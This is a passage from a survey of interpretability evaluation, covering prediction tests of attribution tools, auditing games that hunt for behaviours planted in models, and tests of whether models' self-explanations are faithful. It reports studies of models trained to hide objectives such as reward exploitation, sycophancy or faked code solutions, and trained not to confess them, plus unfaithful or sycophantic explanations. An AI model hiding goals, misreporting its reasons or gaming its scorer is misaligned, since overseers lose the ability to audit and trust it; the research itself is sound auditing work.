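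This did not reliably help users. Fifty-four people played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. With plain gradients, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds, but with Integrated Gradients both got 3. Most testers noticed that the attributions highlighted an unexpected part of the picture, yet some still recommended the model. Testers rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

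The attributions in that experiment were at least correct. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) compared models that relied on a planted tag with models that ignored it. They gave both kinds pictures of dogs with the tag added and measured how closely each gradient map resembled a map that highlights only the tag. The similarity was 0.71 for the model that used the tag and 0.76 for the model that ignored it. A highlighted tag was therefore evidence that the picture contained the tag, but not that the model used it.

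They also asked 200 people to rate models using an attribution, a list of influential training examples, or TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names in advance. Without a warning about possible planted cues, people gave the defective model a median rating of 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 with none. After a warning, only those with TCAV rejected it, giving it a median rating of 2. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure for the same situation and reaches a more favorable conclusion about some methods.

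### A decision tree inside a language model

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted complete rules instead of single cues. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, to make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, watching a film or flagging a policy violation. Each decision is based on a description with ten entries, such as a car's brand, price and condition. Each copy follows its own randomly chosen decision tree, which uses one to four of the entries. A one-entry rule might be to recommend every used car and no new ones.

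The copies also differ in what they learned to say about their decisions:

- A third of them learned only to answer yes or no.
- A third learned to add a faithful rationale, such as "yes, because the condition is used".
- The rest learned to add an unfaithful rationale, taken from a second tree that shares no entries with the real one. Such a model might recommend used cars and explain that it likes leather interiors.

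The predictor consists of two larger language models. GPT-5.1 receives ten descriptions with the model's decisions, plus the output of at most one explanation tool, and writes a guess at the rule. GPT-4.1 then applies that rule to 90 other descriptions. The score is the percentage of the model's decisions on these 90 that GPT-4.1 predicts correctly, and the baseline is the score without a tool.

### The elicitation confounder

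Suppose a tool that reads a model's internal states reveals that the model recommends only used cars. If the model would have given that as its reason when asked, the tool was unnecessary. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder. If an experiment compares the tool with a predictor who never asks the model for its reasons, the tool will get credit for information that asking would have revealed.

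They prove a limit on what a tool can add:

best accuracy with the tool − best accuracy without it ≤ √(I / 2)

I is the average information that the tool's output provides about the model's decision on a new input, beyond what the ten examples, the model's rationale and the input itself provide. It is measured in nats, which are like bits but use the natural logarithm. If a tool supplies 0.005 nats, the limit is √(0.005/2) = 0.05, so it can add at most five percentage points. If the rationale already reveals the whole rule, I is zero and the tool can't add anything.

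The proof starts with an ideal predictor, which always chooses the more probable answer. If it gives "yes" a probability of p, it is right with probability ½ + |p − ½|. A tool can improve this accuracy only by moving p, and the average gain cannot exceed the average size of the move. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then gives the least information that a move of that size requires. For example, an undecided predictor is right half the time. If a tool moves the predictor's estimate to either 55 or 45 per cent, accuracy rises to 55 per cent, and the tool has supplied almost exactly 0.005 nats. The same information may be useless to a predictor that is already 90 per cent sure, because moving to 85 or 95 per cent doesn't change its answer.

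However, the limit applies only to ideal predictors. A real predictor may overlook some of what the ten examples imply, and a tool can help by pointing out what it missed. A measured gain is therefore weaker evidence of new information than the formula suggests.

### Which tools helped

The table gives the percentage of decisions predicted correctly, averaged over all depths and all three subjects. Most figures have a margin of error of about two percentage points.

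| What the predictor received besides ten examples | Models without rationales | Models with faithful rationales | Models with unfaithful rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own rationale | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
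| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

RelP (relevance patching) is a gradient-like method that passes scores backwards through the network under modified rules. The logit lens converts activations from the middle of the network into the words they would produce if they were in the final layer. Circuit tracing draws a graph of how features influence each other on the way to the output.

To get a rationale, the researchers started the model's answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and let it continue. When the model had learned to tell the truth, the rationale helped the predictor more than any tool did. When the model had learned to mislead, the predictor did slightly worse with the rationale than with no help. Only gradients and RelP improved the predictor's score in all three conditions, by about three to six points. The other tools did not reliably help, even though they had access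 to the network's internals.

Zhong and colleagues also ran a simple program that generated 200,000 random decision trees, discarded those that disagreed with the ten examples, and predicted by a vote of the remaining trees. It scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 per cent in the three conditions, close to the two successful tools and better than the rest. The program had no access to the network's internals, but it used the fact that the rule was a decision tree. As in the theorems of Günther and colleagues, background knowledge about the class of possible models can be as valuable as an explanation. The result also means that the predictor without a tool had not used all the information in its ten examples.

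RelP helped more with finding the right entries than these percentages suggest. The researchers compared the entries named in the written rule with those in the real one, using a score that penalises both omissions and false inclusions. For models without rationales, RelP raised this score from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. But to predict decisions, the predictor also needs to know the thresholds and how the entries combine. With four-entry rules, RelP raised the score for entries from 34.0 to 56.7 but prediction accuracy only from 57.2 to 60.8 per cent. A recipient can therefore learn something true and new about a model from an explanation without predicting its decisions much better.

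RelP's advantage over the baseline was largest when other evidence was scarce. With three examples instead of ten, it led by about ten points for models with unfaithful rationales or none. An automated search for better tools tried 78 variations over about 25 hours and gained only one or two more points.

Individual results are much less stable than the averages. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, ran the predictor with RelP five times on a model that had a three-entry rule. The predictor wrote a structurally different rule almost every time, and its accuracy ranged from 47 to 87 per cent. Wang and colleagues also found that many trees are simpler than they look, because the answers at the ends of the branches are random and both sides of a question often lead to the same answer. On the test inputs, a single entry was enough to reproduce 10 of 20 two-entry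 rules and 2 of 20 three-entry rules.

Models that had kept more of their general abilities seemed easier to explain with almost every tool. But they were also easier for the baseline predictor, which had no tool and saw only ten of their decisions. This was because simple rules are easier to guess and learning them does less damage to the model. Once Wang and colleagues took this into account, the relationship disappeared.

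### Which entries are present and which ones mattered

To find out why most tools had failed, Zhong and colleagues then turned each tool's output into a score for each entry. For gradients, they added up the scores of the words in the entry. For the logit lens, they took the strength of the entry's name in the translation. For sparse autoencoders, they added up the activity of every feature whose label mentions the entry. They did this for the 80 car-buying models without rationales, using the five entries with only two possible values, such as new or used.

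These scores vary across entries and models, and the researchers tested three factors that might explain why. A tool may always score some entries higher than others, such as the condition above the colour. It may score some values of an entry higher than others, such as "used" above "new". Or the score may depend on whether the model's rule uses the entry. The researchers added these factors one at a time and measured how much more of the variation each explained.

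| Tool | Which entry it is | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, most active features | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder, favouring rare features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, ranked by gradients | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

A tool that gave the condition 110 points and the colour zero for every model would have 100 per cent in the first column and nothing in the last. The version of the sparse autoencoder that favours rare features comes close to this. On average, about 110 of its feature labels mentioned the car's condition when the rule ignored it, and about 123 when the rule used it. None mentioned the colour, even in models that decided by colour. Ranking the entries by these counts would put condition first and colour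 last for every model. RelP's average score for the colour, by contrast, rose from 1.8 in models that ignored it to 10.0 in models that used it.

The same difference appears when scores are compared in pairs, one from a model whose rule uses an entry and one from a model whose rule does not. With RelP, the score from the model that uses the entry is higher about 90 per cent of the time, and with gradients 85 per cent. With the logit lens and the sparse autoencoders, it is higher about half the time, no better than chance.

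One of the models recommends a car if and only if it is used. When it assessed a used BMW, the active features had labels such as "references to the BMW brand and its products" and "car brands and models". These labels may be accurate, but the predictor already had the car's brand, and the brand made no difference to the decision. Some labels did mention the car's condition, but nothing distinguished them from the rest, so the explanation was much like the bank's list of everything on the applicant's form.

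The features ranked by gradients failed differently. Their labels almost never mentioned any entry on the form, so they avoided restating facts about the car without revealing anything about the rule.

These scores may depend on the wording of the labels, because the count would miss a feature that carries the rule under a vague label such as "affirmative answers". Even in that case, the explanation would still fail, since GPT-5.1 received the same labels and did no better with them.

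### Auditing games

In an auditing game, investigators look for a behaviour that someone else has hidden in a model. Unlike in Pando, they don't know what kind of rule to expect, so they have to think of the right hypothesis before they can test it. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model trained to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. Three of four teams found the objective, and sparse autoencoders were among their tools. A game with human teams is hard to repeat because nobody can search for the secret again after learning it.

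In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They implanted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and a habit of faking solutions to programming problems. They combined two ways of implanting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess it, which made 56 models. The investigator questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. It had 16 attempts with each tool.

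With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tools did not use the model's internal states. With one of them, an auxiliary model wrote many openings for texts and the model under investigation continued them outside the chat format, which raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent. Tools that read or altered internal states helped with some models and hurt with others. The worst was honesty steering, which adds a direction associated with honest answers to the model's activations. It lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent, as steered models often confessed to faults they did not have and the investigator followed up on these false confessions.

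Sparse autoencoders did have one clear success. In one of the models that express scepticism about laws on AI, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation and AI governance and led it to a question it had not thought of asking. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two tools that only prompted the model in varied ways. The elicitation confounder applies here too, because without those two results, the 8 successes would look like evidence that the behaviour could be found only by examining the model's internals.

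The investigator did not always reach the right answer when it had useful evidence. For a model that fakes solutions to programming problems, one of the features was about input and output formats in competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Because of it, a low success rate can result from a weak investigator or from an empty explanation.

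Wang and colleagues trained medical models to choose low doses for Asian patients, then examined two of them with the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. Both models chose the biased answer to the same question. For one model, the lens produced words about the patient being Asian together with "minimal" and "minimizing", which suggests a connection between ethnicity and dose. For the other, it produced only words about the patient being Asian, so the readout itself just repeated part of the question.

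### How the behaviour got there

The success of an audit also depends on how the behaviour was implanted. Sheshadri and colleagues trained half their models on documents that describe the behaviour and half on conversations that demonstrate it. To stop the models from confessing, they trained some to imitate answers that don't reveal it, and others with a method that also penalises confessions. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3 per cent for models trained on documents and then by imitation, and 22.2 per cent for models trained on conversations and then with penalties. On the first group, tools that use internal states raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. On both groups trained with penalties, these tools lowered it by nearly four points.

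These models may have differed in how strongly they showed the behaviour, which would also affect how easy it was to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this. The researchers trained small language models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any discussion of military matters, and adjusted each of seven training methods until the quirk appeared about equally often. Tools still differed greatly in how well they revealed the same quirk, and no ranking of the training methods held across all quirks, tools and models. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

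Quirks were often harder to detect when the model acquired them in a more natural way. One of the seven methods included the quirk in the data of an ordinary training stage instead of adding it afterwards, and its quirks were usually among the hardest to detect. In another experiment, a fresh model learned a quirk only by imitating the answers of a model that already had it. An activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk in 41.1 per cent of cases for the original models and 16.3 per cent for the imitators. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training texts leave a stylistic trace that the tools detect. If so, a tool could score well by recognising the experimenters' training method.

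Planting a rule can also damage a model in ways that make tools look worse. The Pando models scored about 14 per cent lower than the original Gemma on a test of conversation. When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them to follow the same rules, using a gentler method, most of this loss disappeared. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that recovered the most general ability, though this does not show that the damage caused the logit lens's earlier failures.

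Pando's negative results are therefore firm for the models it contains, because the correct rule is known exactly. Zhong and colleagues also argue that tools which struggle with small, explicit rules are unlikely to work in real audits. That is plausible for more complex behaviours, but natural behaviours may differ in other ways too. The sparse autoencoders in their test learned their features from the original Gemma, so they may have had none for a rule planted later. They might do better with a habit that Gemma acquired in its main training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether uplift measured on implanted behaviours carries over to natural ones. Finding out requires separate tests on models whose behaviour nobody planted.

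## Prediction tests of models' explanations of themselves

Language models explain their own decisions on request, so researchers can easily collect explanations of behaviour that nobody planted. Nobody knows the correct explanation of such behaviour to compare the model's with, but researchers can still check what the model's explanation implies. If a model attributes a diagnosis to the patient's age, a reader should be able to guess what it would decide about a younger patient with the same symptoms.

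In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Yanda Chen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues turned this into a test for language models, which they called counterfactual simulatability. A person reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and forms an idea of how the model decides. The person then reads a counterfactual input and either infers the model's answer or concludes that the explanation isn't enough to infer it. The researchers wanted explanations to be general, so that people can infer answers to new inputs, and precise, so that those inferences match the model's actual answers.

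### Why accuracy needs a baseline

The 2023 test measured predictions made with the explanation and did not compare them with predictions made without it. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had each predictor guess twice, once without the explanation and once with it. Their figures show that accuracy with the explanation can be misleading by itself. Without any explanation, predictors correctly guessed 74.6 per cent of the answers that Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave to changed questions. With explanations, they correctly guessed only 69.5 per cent of the answers from Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model from Alibaba. If Gemini's explanations had merely repeated its decisions, they would still have scored about 75 per cent, higher than Qwen's, despite adding nothing to accuracy, while Qwen's raised it by 3.8 percentage points.

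A predictor that is already right most of the time has little room for uplift, so Mayne and colleagues divide the uplift by the largest improvement possible and call the result normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose explanations raise prediction accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86. They close 0.06 of the 0.20 gap to perfect accuracy, so the NSG is 30 per cent. The same gain from a baseline of 0.60 would give only 15 per cent. Perfect prediction scores 100 per cent, no improvement scores zero, and explanations that lower accuracy get a negative score. The measure becomes erratic when the baseline is very high, because at 0.98, for example, one more correct guess in a hundred closes half the gap.

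### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on seven datasets. Six contain records about people, from which the model predicts something such as heart disease, income or whether an employee will soon resign. The seventh contains dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit.

For the six sets of records, each counterfactual input was another record from the same dataset that differed from the original in at most two entries. Using existing records avoids impossible cases. When Mayne and colleagues tried an earlier method, in which a language model edits one concept at a time, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. They took 1,000 pairs from each of the seven datasets and averaged the results over five language models acting as predictors.

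Every model's explanations improved prediction accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the NSG ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. In the Qwen 3 family, the NSG rose with each increase in model size, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models.

No explanation could have brought the NSG to 100 per cent, because the models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues calculated that a predictor that always gave Qwen 3 32B's most frequent answer would reach 77.8 per cent. The model's explanations reached 35.6 per cent, less than half of that.

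The NSG also varied widely between subjects, at 42.8 per cent for diabetes and 6.0 per cent for the dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30.4 per cent, so predictors would have done better without them.

### Explanations that misled every predictor

In one dilemma, the car kills four men if it continues straight ahead and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

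GPT-5.2's original decision could be explained by a tendency to avoid intervening or a tendency to spare women. GPT-5.2 gave the first explanation, but its answer to the swapped version is evidence against it. A test on the original question alone couldn't have distinguished the two explanations. However, each model answered each question only once, so one pair of answers can't rule out that GPT-5.2 was choosing more or less at random.

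Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. Among the models they list, this happened in between 5.8 per cent of cases (Gemini 3 Flash) and 15.1 per cent (Qwen 3 0.6B). The name is a little too strong, because the definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right before they read the explanation. Some of these explanations may have failed to correct a mistake rather than caused one.

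Misleading explanations can also leave out entries that affect the prediction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't mention race or marital status when it explained a prediction about someone's income, but its prediction changed when those entries did. Across the income dataset, however, changes in education and occupation made highly misleading explanations more common, while changes in race, sex or age did not. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly have trouble describing how they use the important entries, and they see little sign of an attempt to hide social bias.

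### Explanations borrowed from another model

Any sensible text about the case might help a predictor, no matter who wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The predictor still had to guess what the original model would do next. The table gives the NSG in per cent, averaged over the three largest models in each family.

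| Family of the model being predicted | Its own explanations | Explanations from other families |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

A model's own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, and the differences are statistically reliable. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would resign. GPT-5.2 stressed her short time at the company, while Sonnet 4.5 named her low salary, junior position, age and education. The models disagreed about a similar employee with more education and more years at the company. All five predictors guessed correctly when they had the model's own explanation and incorrectly when they had the other model's.

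Mayne and colleagues read the advantage as evidence of self-knowledge, meaning that a model has privileged information about how it decides and its explanations convey some of it. The Gemma 3 models had an advantage even though they don't write out any reasoning before answering, so summarising such reasoning can't be the only source of the advantage, though it might be the source in models that reason at length.

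Borrowed explanations produced between 88 and 95 per cent of the gain in the table, although they described a different model's decision. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on a model's knowledge of itself. Models trained on similar text probably judge cases by similar criteria, so an explanation of one model's decision also helps predict another's. The bank employee's story about job security could help a predictor in the same way, if the bank's model treats short employment as most people would.

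The remaining advantage shows that a model's own explanation contains something specific to that model, but not that the model has observed its own workings. If training has taught a model to associate short employment with resignation, that association could shape both its predictions and its explanations, even if the explanations don't report how the predictions were made. *Would this change your answer?* found less favourable results, with no uplift from untrained models' explanations of odd behaviour on open-ended prompts and no sign of privileged access.

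### Planted hints and ordinary questions

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried to train models to give more informative explanations. The explanations were chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Hase and Potts rewarded reasoning that allowed a second model to predict the first model's answer to a counterfactual input. As a baseline, they also ran a predictor that saw the original answer but not the reasoning.

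In some experiments, the original question contained a planted hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option, and the counterfactual input was the same question without the hint. In others, the counterfactual input was a related question written by a language model, which might change "most" to "least" or ask about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. The main results were a gain of 35 points with planted hints and 2 points with related questions.

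Predictions about hints are much easier because each question has only two options. Once the reasoning shows that the hint changed the answer, the predictor knows what the answer would have been without it. In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b agreed with her, and its reasoning mentioned her opinion but not its influence on the answer. After training, it wrote that it would normally say yes but "will adjust my response to align with your perspective".

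A model's answer to a related question may depend on many considerations, so no single admission is enough to predict it. Hase and Potts also made these questions deliberately hard by keeping only those on which the predictor and the model disagreed about the correct answer. A predictor that relied on its own knowledge would therefore tend to guess wrong. On questions about logical inference, the reasoning added 1.5 points to the predictor's accuracy before training and 2.4 points after it. On one set of ethical questions, the gain rose from 1.5 to 3 points.

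On another set of ethical questions and on legal questions, predictions made with the model's reasoning also became more accurate, but so did those of the predictor that was not given the reasoning. Training had made the model's answers more consistent, and so easier to guess, without making its reasoning more informative. If Hase and Potts had measured only accuracy with the reasoning, they would have credited the explanations with this improvement.

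Even the success with hints was narrow. Training raised the detection score, which balances hints correctly detected against false alarms, from 34 to 72 for hints in favour of an option, but only from 53 to 57 for hints against one, such as a comment that marks an option as incorrect. Learning to report the influence of hints did not carry over to the related questions either. A large gain on planted hints is therefore good evidence that a model will report one kind of influence, but little evidence about its explanations in general.

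### Human readers gain confidence more than accuracy

All these tests used language models as predictors. For *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) also recruited 28 people. The participants saw a yes-or-no question and the answer of a "robot" (actually GPT-4), then guessed the robot's answer to a follow-up question. They guessed again after seeing GPT-4's explanation.

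With the explanations, people's accuracy in predicting the model rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or about 14 more correct guesses in 700, which could well be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. The explanations made them think they understood the model much better but hardly improved their predictions.

Judging by their notes, participants did well when the follow-up question involved a criterion stated in the explanation. For example, one explanation mentioned programmes that give pupils free or cheaper lunches, and a participant applied that fact to a question about guaranteed school meals. Participants did badly when the explanation offered a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the follow-up. After reading a comparison of mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, another participant abandoned a correct guess and concluded that the model would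 call police work dangerous.

Language models gained far more than people did from the same kind of explanation, about 15 points for a stronger predictor and 30 for a weaker one. These figures may not be comparable with the human ones. Every human participant had to choose an answer, but the models had to decide whether they could infer one at all, so part of their gain may come from attempting more guesses. On the items that people judged, the model's guess matched the human guess only about 60 per cent of the time, and random guesses would match half the time. An explanation that helps a language model predict an answer may therefore not help a person.

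### Reasoning that describes the passage

Hong and Roth later compared different kinds of explanation in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to a second question about the same passage. Some explanations were attributions put into words, for example by naming the sentence that most influenced the answer. The models wrote the others themselves, either as reasoning before the answer or as a short justification afterwards. The table gives the uplift in percentage points. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the model's answer exactly.

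| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten fluently by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Fluency didn't help. A fixed template that quoted the influential sentence did much better than a fluent paraphrase of the attribution. Single words were nearly useless, presumably because a word such as "founded" reveals little about how the model interpreted the passage.

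In one case where step-by-step reasoning helped, the follow-up question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, GPT-5-mini predicted that the model would give a date. With the model's reasoning, which included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. But any careful reader could have found that fact in the passage. Asking a different question prevents label leakage only if the reasoning about the original question doesn't also answer the new one.

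Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from information that helps predict the answers of any model reading the passage.

The studies also differ on which kind of explanation is best. Step-by-step reasoning was far ahead in this comparison, but Hong and Roth found it no better than short justifications in their earlier tests with model predictors. For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues found the final explanation more useful than the reasoning, which was more than five times as long. Differences between the tasks probably explain this better than differences in how faithful the reasoning is. Reasoning about a passage likely picks out facts needed to answer later questions, while reasoning about a patient mostly buries the deciding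 factor in other text.

### What drives the differences

The size of a gain depends heavily on which counterfactual inputs the researchers choose. In further tests on Qwen 3 32B, Mayne and colleagues let the changed record differ from the original in up to one, three or five entries. NSG fell as this limit rose. An explanation of one decision covers similar cases, and the decision in a less similar case may depend on factors that did not need to be in the explanation.

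Distant questions can also test something other than whether the explanation is faithful. Mayne and colleagues take an example from the 2023 work by Chen and others, in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Predicting the model's answer requires knowing what it believes a dollar bill weighs, so even a perfectly faithful explanation may not help.

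The wording of the changed question also affected how well people did. In Hong and Roth's study, participants gained six points on follow-ups that added background facts to the original question and lost two points on those GPT-3.5 wrote freely. These differences are uncertain because there were only 100 guesses of each kind. The baselines differed much more, ranging from 36 to 82 per cent.

Explanations also helped stronger predictors less. The two strongest that Mayne and colleagues used, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, gained about 5 points from explanations, while the three weaker ones gained 11 to 12. The difference remains after dividing by the room for improvement. On their figures, the NSG is about 23 per cent for the strong predictors and 33 to 36 per cent for the weak ones. The same explanation can therefore be less informative to a better predictor, just as Lewis's "stale news"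 depends on the listener. The five predictors largely agreed on how to rank the 18 models, however, so comparisons between models are more reliable than any single figure. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their predictors were not the best available even at the time.

Part of the weaker predictors' improvement may have nothing to do with the model's reasons. Without explanations, all five predictors too often expected a changed record to change the answer. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change in 17 to 39 per cent of cases, and explanations reduced this to 12 to 20 per cent. Mayne and colleagues interpret this as explanations correcting the predictors' errors, and they may be right. But any text that made the original answer sound well founded could also make a predictor less inclined to expect a change. That would raise its accuracy on these cases even if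 the text were unfaithful.

Hong and Roth worried about the opposite habit, in which predictors repeat the model's original answer, and found that explanations usually made their model predictors do this less. A researcher could separate the effect of explanations on this habit from real information by comparing the explanation with one that only defends the original answer, or by reporting the gain separately for answers that changed and those that didn't.

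### Reading a positive gain and a zero

A positive gain proves that the explanation gave the predictor useful information that it had not got from the question, the answer and its own knowledge. This rules out pure repetition, unless the predictor had failed to use something already in the question or answer. Concluding that the information concerns this particular model also requires the comparison with borrowed explanations. For the GPT-5 family, the relevant figure is therefore the 4.3 points by which the models' own explanations beat those of other families, rather than the full NSG of 35.9 per cent.

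Even that advantage would not make every explanation faithful, because a gain is an average. GPT-5.2 explained itself usefully in most subjects, but it also claimed to follow a principle that it abandoned when the men and women swapped places. An average gain may be enough for a developer choosing between two models, but it gives an applicant little assurance that the one explanation they received for a refusal is faithful.

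A gain of zero is harder to interpret. The explanation may be empty, or the predictor may already have known its content. It may also contain information that the chosen questions don't test. If a bank tells an applicant that debts of €6,000 or less would have reversed its decision, and a researcher then changes only her late payments, the explanation won't improve the predictions. Or the explanation may have helped on some questions and misled on as many others. An explanation that corrects ten of a hundred guesses and makes ten others wrong has the same average as no explanation, so researchers should report both counts.

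An honest explanation can also score zero. In one dilemma with five deaths either way, GPT-5.2's explanation was that it was picking a case arbitrarily because it had to choose. If that was true, the explanation was faithful and informative about the model, but it could not help anyone predict the next choice. It earns no credit under NSG because the predictor has to name one answer. A predictor that could give a probability instead could use this information by moving its estimate to 50 per cent.

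A clearly negative gain, by contrast, shows that explanations are not empty. The explanations Gemma 3 12B gave for its moral choices changed the predictors' guesses, mostly for the worse. Predictors who knew the explanations were misleading could have predicted the model's behaviour better by discounting them.

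## Prediction tests of tools that read a model's internals

If models have privileged information about how they decide, as Mayne and colleagues' comparison suggests, their activations are an obvious place to look for it. Several recent tools translate activations into sentences, which are often fluent and relevant to the case. But a network computes its activations from the input, so these sentences may only repeat what anyone could learn by reading the input. To test whether a tool adds anything, researchers need a baseline predictor that is given only the input text.

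### How activations become words

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. Researchers call the model under study the target, and the model that describes the target's activations in words the verbaliser.

Patchscopes is the simplest method and usually needs no training. The researcher runs the target model on a text, such as one about the Eiffel Tower, and copies the activation of the last token. The researcher then pastes this activation into a second run, often of the same model, on an unfinished sentence such as "The name of the city is". If the model continues with "Paris", the researcher concludes that the activation contained information about the city.

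Models do not normally receive activations in this way, so other methods train the verbaliser. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains it on activations paired with questions whose answers the researchers know, often because they wrote the target's instructions. Activation oracles get similar training, and users can then ask them anything, such as whether the target suspects it is being tested. However, the question itself can prompt a plausible guess. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) found that simple rewording shifted its oracles' scores by up to 10 per cent in either direction.

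Their own tool, the natural-language autoencoder (NLA), needs no questions. It consists of two copies of the target, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, which learn together:

1. Claude writes summaries of many short texts. The verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the activation at the end of the text, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.
2. The verbaliser then describes new activations without any summaries to imitate.
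3. The reconstructor tries to rebuild each activation from the description alone.
4. Training rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, and adjusts the reconstructor to come closer next time.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

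A perfect reconstruction has a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 1, and always guessing the mean gives 0. The first step usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic, where the researchers work, says in its public account of the method that an explanation is good if it "leads to an accurate reconstruction". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can single out an activation without describing what it does in the model, much as a fingerprint identifies a person. A description could do this by copying part of the input. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of the text and no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for one of their NLAs.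 A verbaliser could therefore earn much of its reward by restating the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences from the text. They point out that the descriptions are too short to copy all of it, but the 12-token result suggests that copying a little may be enough.

### A baseline that reads only the text

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, checked a test that earlier researchers had used to evaluate verbalisers. The target reads a text that mentions, for example, the United States, and the verbaliser has to name the country's currency from the target's activations. Other questions are about foods, athletes, products and stars. The baseline was the same language model, given the text and the question but no activations. The table gives the average share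 of correct answers.

| Method | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

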